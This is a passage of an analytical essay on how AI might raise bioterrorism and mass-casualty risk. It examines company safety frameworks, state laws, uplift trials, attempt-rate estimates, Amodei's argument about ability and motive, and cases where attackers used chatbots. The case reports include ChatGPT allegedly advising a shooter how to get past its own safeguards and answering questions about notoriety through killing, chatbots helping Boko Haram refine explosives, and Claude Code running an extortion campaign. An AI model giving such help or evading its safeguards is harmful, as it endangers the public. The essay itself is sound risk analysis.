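The attackers in the table differ in skill, money and number, and none of them has a stated aim. OpenAI elsewhere refers to "malicious actors", and Anthropic and Google refer to "threat actors". These terms imply an intent to harm, but they fit an extortionist as well as someone who wants to kill everybody. In an earlier version of its policy, excerpted in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic justified its safeguards by saying that the model "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". This claim is about how many people would be able to attack and doesn't address how many of them would do so.

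Some of the descriptions fit people from the historical record. Aum Shinrikyo resembles the well-resourced team, and the novice is closer to the lone actors in the CBRN databases. Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders", including the chief executive, once AI can automate the work of top research teams. If the FBI is right about the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins was a malicious insider at his own laboratory. OpenAI's definition also covers accidents, which need no motive.

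Google comes closest to considering how often people attack. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable based partly on the "historical incidence and severity of related events". But past attackers faced technical obstacles that a more capable model might remove, so a low rate of past attacks could make such a model look safer than it is.

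In July 2026 Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios that the company's models had not reached a critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). A month later Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed its lower weapons threshold. Both companies may be right, because their models and thresholds differ and Anthropic was allowing for uncertainty.

### Fifty deaths in California and New York

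California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk without describing a human attacker. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, but the definition doesn't specify who receives the help. The definition also covers a model that evades human control or that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because murder requires intent, the definition comes closest to addressing motive when the model itself is the attacker.

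New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It mentioned a human attacker only as an "intervening human actor", and harm caused by that actor would be attributed to a developer only if the actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Later amendments aligned the definition of catastrophic risk with California's. Neither law requires anyone to estimate how many people want to cause such harm.

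A threshold of 50 casualties covers attacks on a scale that does not require a state. An attack with as many dead and injured as Omar Mateen's in Orlando would qualify if it involved a CBRN weapon and a model's expert help. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the Californian definition in separate documents.

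The difference affects how well researchers can estimate how common the motive is. Enough people have tried to kill 50 strangers for researchers to estimate how often it happens, though they would still have to guess how many of those attackers would use a disease. Attempts to kill as many people as COVID-19 did are so rare that there is hardly any basis for an estimate.

### Volunteers in a laboratory

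Companies can test ability directly in an uplift trial. Researchers give people a task, let a randomly chosen group use an AI model, and compare how well people do with and without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025. About half of the novices could use AI models, and the rest had only the Internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the Internet group.

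The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The mid-2025 models therefore did not give many novices a virologist's skills, although they may have helped a little. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

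The participants were recruited volunteers, and the researchers assigned them to the two groups at random. The groups therefore had similar motives on average, and any difference beyond chance came from what the AI enabled people to do. Random assignment is the right way to measure uplift, but because it holds motive constant, the trial can't show how many people would start such a project for their own reasons, or whether access to an AI model would lead more people to start.

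The trial's participants also had a reason to keep going, because they had agreed to take part, and the researchers gave them a laboratory. A real attacker would have to find a workplace, hide his work and persist through repeated failure with nobody expecting him to turn up. He might give up sooner than a volunteer, or he might be far more determined.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Anders Breivik, who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. They argue from this and other evidence that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally learn by working beside an expert. If they are right, a trial with ordinary volunteers could underestimate what a determined attacker would manage with the same help.

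Breivik's case shows that a motivated amateur can acquire difficult skills. But people remember him because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the would-be bombers who tried something similar and failed. Most of his victims also died in the shooting, not the bombing. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011, and he then killed 69 others in a shooting attack, which fits Peter Bergen's observation that terrorists prefer methods that work.

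### How many people would try?

Working out what a trial result means for public safety requires an estimate of the number of attempts. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, makes such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). It covers one scenario, in which an individual, or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a larger organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

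His model multiplies much the same terms as the calculation of expected attacks, but it treats people with different levels of training separately. It also includes the chance that a release would start an epidemic and the expected number of deaths.

Righetti puts the present risk at 0.15 per cent a year. He then imagines an AI model that helps science graduates plan an attack and raises the share of them able to make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. Without further safeguards, the yearly risk would rise to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He proposes testing such a model in a three-month randomised trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues was similar but shorter, and its result fell well short of a ten-point gain.

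The table gives his central estimates for three groups of people.

| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with the imagined AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
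| The same, with the imagined AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The row for how many people would try now is the number that the frameworks leave out. Righetti used several methods to estimate it, and they disagree enormously:

- He judged that about two known cases in 30 years involved science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. That gives 0.01 attempts per million people a year.
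- If attempts worldwide were about as common as the publicly listed plots to kill American presidents, the rate would be 0.1.
- Taking the number of people with beliefs that might justify such an attack, and the share of extremists who act violently on their beliefs, gives a minimum somewhere between 0.00002 and 0.01.
- Biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters gave answers for science graduates that ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti found some of these unreasonably high and suspected that people had misread the question.

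The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest. Righetti settled on rates near the middle and gave each a wide margin of error. His rate for graduates is about a thirtieth of the one-in-a-million rate that *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* used in Sotos's formula. He shows where his figure comes from, so a critic can dispute a particular comparison rather than a general view of human nature.

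Righetti also drops the independence assumption in two places. He assumes biologists are ten times as likely to try as other graduates, because they know such weapons are possible and have a better chance of success. Amodei suspects the opposite, that people with long training are less likely than others to want mass death. The disagreement matters a great deal for the present risk, because on Righetti's central figures biologists account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the attempts by people able to succeed. With the AI he imagines, their share falls to about a fifth, and the typical attacker becomes a graduate with no special training in biology.

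Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts among everyone except the biologists once AI can help them, reasoning that more people will try something if they expect it to work. The 2018 report made a similar argument about willingness, but based it on anonymity and distance rather than hope of success. Without the doubling, Righetti's central figures give a yearly risk of roughly 0.65 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, so a little under half of the increase he attributes to AI comes from a guess about motive.

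Righetti also estimates that, of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would last three months, 16 per cent six months and 8 per cent a year. He based this on bomb plots, studies of how terrorists prepare and a survey of forecasters. As a rough check, he looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Because most people would stop within half a year, he concludes that AI would have to speed novices up a great deal to add much risk.

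Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, close to Righetti's. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because everyone was answering the same questions with very little data. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 per cent to nearly 13 per cent a year.

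For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Even with such a model, the median estimate was 0.4 per cent if AI models had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

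Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but later testing found that a model had already done so by April 2025. They were probably better at judging biology than at predicting AI. Their overall figure also combines ability and motive. Two experts can both answer 0.3 per cent even if one thinks many people could start an epidemic but hardly anyone would, and the other thinks the reverse. They should still disagree about how much AI would add. The survey therefore asked separately about attempts and persistence, and Righetti used those answers in his own estimates.

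### What the companies can measure

The AI companies have good reasons to define thresholds by ability. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that it be measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A company can test a model's knowledge of biology, pay for a trial and block dangerous answers, but it can't count the people who want to kill millions and can do little to reduce their number. Assuming that a few such people exist is also cautious, since groups such as RISE and Aum have wanted mass death.

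The calculation also supports them. Because its terms multiply, a safeguard that halves the number of people able to carry out an attack halves the expected number of attacks, whether one person in a million or one in a billion has murderous intent. As long as ability and motive are independent, a company can rank its safeguards by how much they reduce the risk without knowing that rate.

The ranking does not show how much risk a safeguard removes. Righetti's imagined AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a safeguard that prevented nine-tenths of the increase would save 10,800 lives a year. If people were 100 times less willing to attack than he assumes, the same safeguard would save 108. Every test of the AI and every trial with volunteers would give the same results in both cases. The safeguard would also cost the same amount of money and take up as much of the time of biologists whose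 legitimate questions it blocked. The expense and lost time would be easy to justify if the safeguard saved 10,800 lives a year, but much more debatable if it saved 108.

The companies' own standards are vague on this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". If a model raised the yearly chance of such an attack from one in a billion to two in a billion, the risk would double but remain negligible. Whether that counts as "significantly more likely" depends on whether one considers the relative increase or the absolute risk, and judging the absolute risk requires an estimate of how often people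 attempt such attacks.

OpenAI goes further, writing that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN risks. That probability depends on how many people would try to cause such harm, but the framework gives neither that number nor a method for estimating it. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 sets out a formal model of the danger from misaligned AI, but, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its treatment of chemical and biological weapons is less formal.

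Ralph Merkle's objection to Joy's ban also applies to the argument from multiplication. A filter that stops nine users out of ten may stop the curious and the half-hearted but let through the most determined, in which case it removes much less than nine-tenths of the danger. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling for protections that users cannot reliably get around over time, and for stronger ones against well-resourced teams. But testing how hard a filter is to beat does not show how many people would keep trying.

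Righetti expects the rate of attempts to remain harder to estimate than the other terms, and he thinks government agencies with private information could do better than outsiders. Some of the specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year in the United States intended to use the poison ricin, about 30 times what public cases suggest. AI companies also have evidence that researchers lacked before, because people who might once have given up without leaving a trace now ask a chatbot questions. In September 2026, WDBO reported, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. A count of such requests would include students and novelists as well as plotters, and would miss anyone running a model on their own computer. Even so, regular counts that also recorded what people seemed to want would give the companies a better basis for estimating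 attempts than plots against American presidents do.

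## Dario Amodei's argument about ability and motive

Anthropic's framework contains almost nothing about what an attacker wants, but Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has written about the subject. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, discusses five dangers of powerful AI. The second is that anyone will be able to rent the equivalent of a genius, and that some people will use it to kill. Amodei argues that individuals have so rarely killed on a huge scale because the people who could do it mostly don't want to, and he thinks AI will end this protection.

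### The passage from Joy

Amodei calls this part of the essay "A surprising and terrible empowerment", a phrase of Bill Joy's. He read Joy's essay when it came out and still admires it, although he rejects relinquishment. He also quotes a long passage from it, with cuts. One ellipsis removes the sentence in which Joy (2000) says that knowledge alone will be enough, along with the term knowledge-enabled mass destruction and the point about self-replication. (He also drops the word "highly" from "highly protected information" without marking the cut, which does no harm.)

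The missing sentence would have shown where the two men differ. Amodei points out that anyone can look up a genome, but making a biological weapon still takes "an enormous amount of expertise", including practical know-how that can't be found with a search engine. He worries that AI could coach an ordinary person through the work for weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a computer problem.

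Amodei presents his own analysis, that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, as "what Joy is pointing to". Joy did not divide the problem that way and wrote very little about motive. In Joy's main example, *The White Plague*, a biologist has the ability before the motive, whereas Amodei's attacker has the motive first and gets the ability from AI. The people Amodei is worried about are also harder to monitor than a laboratory's biologists, because nobody has a list of them.

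### The virologist and the loner

The argument goes in four steps:

1. Releasing a plague takes rare skill. A person who has it probably holds a doctorate in molecular biology and has a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality.
2. Such a person has a lot to lose and is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, meaning that the people most able to do it are the least likely to want to.
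3. AI supplies the skill without the years of training that select for such people. A "disturbed loner" could have a virologist's ability and still want what he wanted before.
4. There may be many such loners, and if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Suppose that 10,000 experts can carry out an attack today and that one in ten million of them would be willing. The expected number of people both able and willing is 0.001. If AI then gives the same ability to 100 million other people, of whom one in a million would be willing, that number rises about 100,000-fold, to about 100.

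The correlation does less work in this calculation than one might think. The table keeps everything the same except the experts' willingness.

| Share of experts who are willing | Willing experts among 10,000 | Total once 100 million others are able |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10 million | 0.001 | about 100 |
| one in a million (same as everyone else) | 0.01 | about 100 |
| one in 100,000 (more than everyone else) | 0.1 | about 100 |

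The total is about 100 in every row. If Amodei is right about the correlation, the good behaviour of experts is no guide to how everyone else would behave, so the past should reassure us less. But the danger he predicts would be just as great without the correlation, because it depends on the rate of attempts among ordinary people, which he does not estimate. Righetti's central estimate for people without a science degree is 0.01 attempts per million a year, or one a year among 100 million people.

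The number of experts also has little effect on the total. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two specialists' estimates of how many people in American universities could misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night. Starting with 50 experts instead of 10,000 would cut the first figure in the example 200-fold but leave the total at about 100.

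Amodei acknowledges exceptions to his rule and names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo. He says none of them used a contagious germ because even they lacked the ability. This explanation fits Aum, which by his account tried to produce Ebola as well as anthrax. It is less convincing for Ivins, who, if he was guilty, seems to have wanted to frighten the public into valuing his vaccine. A contagious germ would have been a poor choice for that purpose even if he could have made one.

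Amodei's footnote on Aum mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, the leader of the movement. Its leader was Shoko Asahara, and Endo was one of his followers. The mistake matters a little because it attributes the motive and the ability to the same man. Asahara wanted mass death but could not have made a weapon himself, while his scientists had some of the skill. Aum therefore got around the correlation between ability and motive without AI, by recruiting able people and changing what they wanted. A loner with a capable AI model would not have to recruit or persuade such people.

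### Educated terrorists

Research on terrorists' education seems to contradict the second step. Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey found that more than half of the university-educated jihadists in their study had taken scientific or technical degrees, and that engineering was the most popular subject. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen also cites *Engineers of Jihad*, in which the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog examined 335 terrorists, including jihadists, right-wing extremists and left-wing extremists. Engineering was again by far the most popular subject among those who had attended university.

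Amodei replies that the people who succeed at hard attacks will be skilled, even if skilled people are less likely than others to try, because unskilled people who try will fail.

He is right that this can happen. Imagine a million people, of whom 100,000 are highly skilled. Ten of the skilled people (one in 10,000) want to carry out an attack, as do 900 of the others (one in 1,000). Half of the skilled attackers succeed, but only one in 1,000 of the unskilled do, so about five successful attackers are highly skilled and about one is not. Somebody who studied only successful attacks would find that 85 per cent of the attackers were highly skilled, and might conclude that skilled people are more likely to be violent, although in this population they are a tenth as likely to be.

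Bergen and Pandey's sample is open to this objection because they chose people responsible for five major attacks, which leaves out would-be terrorists who were too incompetent to succeed. The popularity of engineering in the sample also needs to be compared with its popularity among students in the same countries. But Amodei's reply shows only that the evidence is compatible with a negative correlation, not that there is one.

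Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few biologists want to carry one out, but it doesn't show whether they are less likely to want to than other people, since people without the skill can't carry one out. A proper test would compare how often biologists and other people commit violence that anyone could manage, such as shootings.

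The research on education may matter more for what it suggests about whom AI would help first. Most of the terrorists in these studies lacked the ability that Amodei has in mind, since an engineering degree doesn't teach virology. But he thinks that, without safeguards, models are close to being able to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. If so, the first people AI would help include the kind of graduate whom terrorist groups already recruit. A disturbed loner who left school at 16 might need a more capable model.

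Righetti assumes that biologists are ten times as likely to make an attempt as other science graduates, which departs even further from Amodei's argument. The experts and forecasters he surveyed thought the gap was even larger.

Righetti and Amodei may both be right, because Amodei discusses what people want and Righetti counts attempts. If biologists were a tenth as likely as others to want mass death, but 100 times as likely to act on that wish because they expected to succeed, they would make ten times as many attempts per person.

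### What he calls the best objection

Amodei writes that the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who might misuse a model may not do so, even if it could help them make a weapon. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. They might dislike a weapon that could infect them, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many of them have, and can't easily be aimed at particular victims. The work would also take months even with an AI's help, and most of them may not have the patience.

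The specialists Olvera interviewed make a similar objection about a more rational attacker. People who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks and benefits, she writes, and a disease is a bad weapon. The attacker can't aim it or control when it spreads, and he can't vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. For almost any purpose, a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes several of these easier, so a disease may be no more attractive by comparison than before. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) also concludes that terrorists will most likely use AI to make conventional attacks more effective.

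This is a serious problem for the take-up assumption, but it is weakest for the attacker who matters most, the one who wants to kill millions. He cannot do that with a rifle, however good the advice he gets. The argument from costs and benefits shows that such attackers are unusual, but little else about them.

Impatience supports the objection but is probably not enough by itself. At Righetti's estimated rate of persistence, if all 100 willing people in the example got through the first month, 16 would still be at work after half a year. The number would fall below one only if most of them never started.

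### Fashions in murder

In a footnote to the objection, Amodei writes that styles of mass murder spread "almost as a grotesque sort of fad". Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and new serial killers often copied famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, serial killing became less common and mass shootings became more common. He knows of no new technology that caused the change and thinks killers were copying one another.

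Research on imitation gives this some support. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. He also notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people inspired by a group but unconnected to it carried out half of them. That rise is weaker evidence of imitation, because wars and propaganda also changed during those years. But it shows that the number of people willing to attack can triple within a decade without any new weapon.

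If killers copy methods that other killers have used rather than look for the deadliest one, biological weapons could remain unpopular long after they become easy to make. According to a study Righetti cites, COVID-19 does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed the whole world what a disease can do. But a deliberate pandemic would give killers someone to imitate, which COVID-19 did not, since nobody is known to have started it.

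Imitation would also make years without an attack weaker evidence that the danger is small. Suppose the expected number of attacks in a decade is one. If attackers decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is 63 per cent. If they copy one another so closely that attacks come in waves of ten, the expected number of waves is 0.1, and the chance of any attack is only about 10 per cent. But a decade with a wave would have ten attacks. Preventing the first attack would therefore be worth much more than preventing a later one.

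### "It only has to materialize once"

Amodei accepts that the objection may turn out to be correct, but calls it "very flimsy protection to rely on". He argues that disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are often patient. The desire to kill as many people as possible will probably arise sooner or later, he writes, and it suggests biological weapons as the method. However rare that motive is, "it only has to materialize once". Like Joy, he warns that selective weapons could attract more killers. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

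Thorstad's objection to Ord applies here too, because "extremely rare" can describe widely different rates. Among 100 million people able to carry out an attack, the chance that at least one is willing is 63 per cent if the rate is one in 100 million, but 1 per cent if it is one in ten billion. Amodei's reply may justify precautions at either rate, but an attack is likely only at the higher one.

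Amodei doesn't have to assume that ability and motive are independent, since his argument begins by denying that experts and other people are equally willing to kill. He only has to assume that a loner who gains the ability from an AI model keeps his wish to kill. That is plausible, and gaining the ability may even strengthen the wish. Specialists in assessing threats of violence told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning, and that getting technical information for a plan gives people "a feeling of power".

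Amodei's argument also requires only that the number of people who want mass death not stay at zero. In a footnote, he describes that number as rising and falling with fashion. Groups such as RISE and Aum are reasonable evidence that it doesn't stay at zero. But he doesn't consistently distinguish wanting to kill from wanting to kill millions. He predicts that people "with the motivation to kill but lower ability" will start to carry out such attacks, as they already do with school shootings. The number of school shooters is a poor guide to how many people would kill millions of strangers.

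The take-up assumption is the one Amodei's argument cannot do without. He nearly states it when he claims that the wish to kill as many people as possible suggests biological weapons. The hijackers are mixed evidence for it. They were patient, wanted many deaths and did something unprecedented, so novelty does not rule out an attack. But Righetti notes that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft because of the plan's "scale and complexity", and that both al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists to weapons that do not spread from person to person. A loner has fewer people he wants to spare, but he usually lacks a group's patience. Amodei's answer needs an attacker who is as indifferent to who dies as a loner and as persistent as the hijackers. Such people are possible, and Aum came close to being a group of them, but they must be much rarer than people with only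 one of these qualities.

### Published responses

News coverage made the argument sound simpler than it is. Axios's summary ran extracts from the essay, joined by ellipses, under the heading "Rising terror threat". The extracts begin with Amodei's concession that many terrorists are relatively well educated and go straight on to his fear of biology. In the essay, he raises the point about education as an apparent problem for his view and then answers it. The extracts also include his description of disturbed, unpredictable attackers, which reads as another reason for alarm, although in the essay it is part of the best objection to his view.

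Several writers on biosecurity and extremism accept the core of the argument. In *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a University of Virginia blogger who follows AI and biology considers the changed relation between motive and ability the key point for biosecurity. The blogger adds that a model could also coach someone who was merely reckless. The extremism research network GNET observes that carrying out mass harm takes special knowledge, while wanting to does not, and that AI is narrowing this gap. Neither source estimates how many people want to cause mass harm.

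Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person who meant harm. This is compatible with Amodei's fear if the experts are describing the present and he is describing a later time, after the shift from biologists to other graduates that Righetti's figures imply.

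Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, pointed out that Amodei had been giving most of these warnings for years. He called the essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, since it recommends safeguards that Anthropic advertises, though he did not think Amodei was insincere. The commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, but not to think it wrong. Amodei also says that the filters that block biological weapons research account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that competitors could save money by leaving them out. In an interview about a year after his Senate testimony (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei compared these risks to ghosts, because they did not yet exist but were approaching fast, and said it was "actually dangerous to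 cry wolf".

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the best objection as "People Don't Do Things". He agrees that people who seriously try are rare and mostly incompetent, and that the world would otherwise already look very different. He replies, much as Rees did to Pinker, that a few extreme events do most of the harm. The first successful attack could therefore be a catastrophe, with no smaller ones beforehand to warn people. By then it would also be too late to withdraw any model that its developer had released for anyone to download.

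Zvi also thinks imperfect safeguards are worth having because serious attempts are rare. He writes that a determined user can get around any filter, but that most people with bad intentions won't, for the same reasons they don't do much else. So he thinks making misuse "sufficiently hard and annoying" works for now. This is probably true of the disturbed loner, but a group as persistent as Aum would be much harder to deter.

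## Attackers known to have used AI in 2025 and 2026

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before it exploded, and nobody else died. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning, so his attack was an early test of Amodei's prediction that AI will let people who want to kill do so on a huge scale.

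### A stunt in Las Vegas

Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). A search engine could probably have answered most of this. He was a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, so he needed less instruction than most people.

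In the notes he left, he wrote that "Americans only pay attention to spectacles and violence" and called the explosion a "stunt" and a "wake-up call", according to Bussey's *Questions grow about soldier’s Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (2025). He also wanted to "cleanse" his mind of the friends he had lost and the lives he had taken. Officials said his writings showed that he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*. Police first counted seven people with minor injuries and later six.

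This fits Brian Jenkins's 1975 claim that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. But the public evidence is incomplete because the military classified a manifesto from Livelsberger's phone. Police also judged in their final report that the bomb could have caused mass casualties, so he was at least willing to take that risk.

On the same morning, a man inspired by Islamic State drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, according to Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of technology. They cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt tools that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. Both chatbots and trucks fit that description.

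### The anti-life bomber

Guy Bartkus was closer to the attacker that Bostrom and Torres imagined. On 17 May 2025 he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, destroying the building, injuring others and killing himself. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) quotes a recording in which he allegedly said, "Basically I'm anti-life." He described IVF as the epitome of "pro-life ideology". Prosecutors attributed the attack to anti-natalism, which opposes bringing people into existence, and pro-mortalism, which holds that it is better not to exist.

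Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that wanted to end human life to end suffering. But at least one individual with a philosophy of this kind, Bartkus, has carried out an attack, and he used AI to prepare for it. According to the FBI, his friend Daniel Park shared his "belief that people shouldn't exist".

The bomber did not try to kill as many people as he could. The clinic was closed, and he could have driven to a busy shopping centre instead. He wanted a large explosion, since he had discussed with an AI chat application how to create the most powerful blast. Investigators had not established why he chose that clinic or whether he meant to die. He seems most likely to have been attacking a symbol of birth, though someone who thinks non-existence is best has little reason to object to more deaths.

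Bartkus got more help from Park than from AI. In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors alleged that Park sent him large amounts of explosive ingredients, and that the two ran experiments in a garage while Park stayed at his home for two weeks. The AI conversation was three days before Park arrived. According to the criminal complaint, Park had begun buying the main ingredient in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Relatives said he had made pro-mortalist statements since high school, which suggests that his beliefs did not come from a chatbot.

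### Shooters and notoriety

The deadlier cases in North America involve guns. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists violent people who had used ChatGPT. One is the student accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University in 2025. Florida alleges that he had asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious. As the state quotes it, ChatGPT answered that an attack with fewer victims could still get national coverage in some circumstances.

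If the allegation is true, he wanted fame, and the number of deaths mattered to him only as a way to get it. A disease would suit such a person badly, because it kills slowly and investigators may never identify who released it. But someone who wants to be more notorious than earlier killers has a reason to kill more people than they did, so a wish for fame does not reliably limit how many people an attacker would try to kill.

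In February 2026 a shooter attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and nine people died, by Florida's count. A Mother Jones investigation found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026). The magazine also found that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards, Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

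British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

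A 25-year-old investment bank analyst in Florida described to ChatGPT how he meant to kidnap, rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's safety systems flagged the conversation, the information reached the FBI, and he pleaded guilty, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

### Organised groups

A cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, according to findings by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026).

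The most detailed account of how a terrorist organisation uses AI comes from Nigeria. Ingram's *The handler was the app* reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 people who had left Boko Haram or a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using chatbots to make explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics. Some fighters wanted to cross the trenches around an army base by copying a motorcycle jump from a film, and AI gave them instructions. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reported that eight fighters made the jump in training and 18 died trying.

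Juelich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members told her that it had considered mass-casualty weapons. This supports Bergen's view that a lack of ability rather than interest has held violent organisations back. The group was willing to lose 18 men learning a motorcycle stunt, so it also has the persistence that most lone actors lack.

### Extortion

Computer crime offers the best evidence that AI can let one person do the work of a team. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The tool helped him break into networks, decide which data to take, set ransoms based on the victims' finances, and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

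He wanted money, which limited the harm he did. He threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims out of their systems, so the hospitals could keep treating patients. He also needed his victims to stay solvent enough to pay. If all 17 had paid $500,000, he would have collected $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the $1 billion in property damage that California's law uses as a threshold for catastrophic risk. Ransoms are only part of the cost of such a crime, but the gap is very large, and Anthropic reported no deaths.

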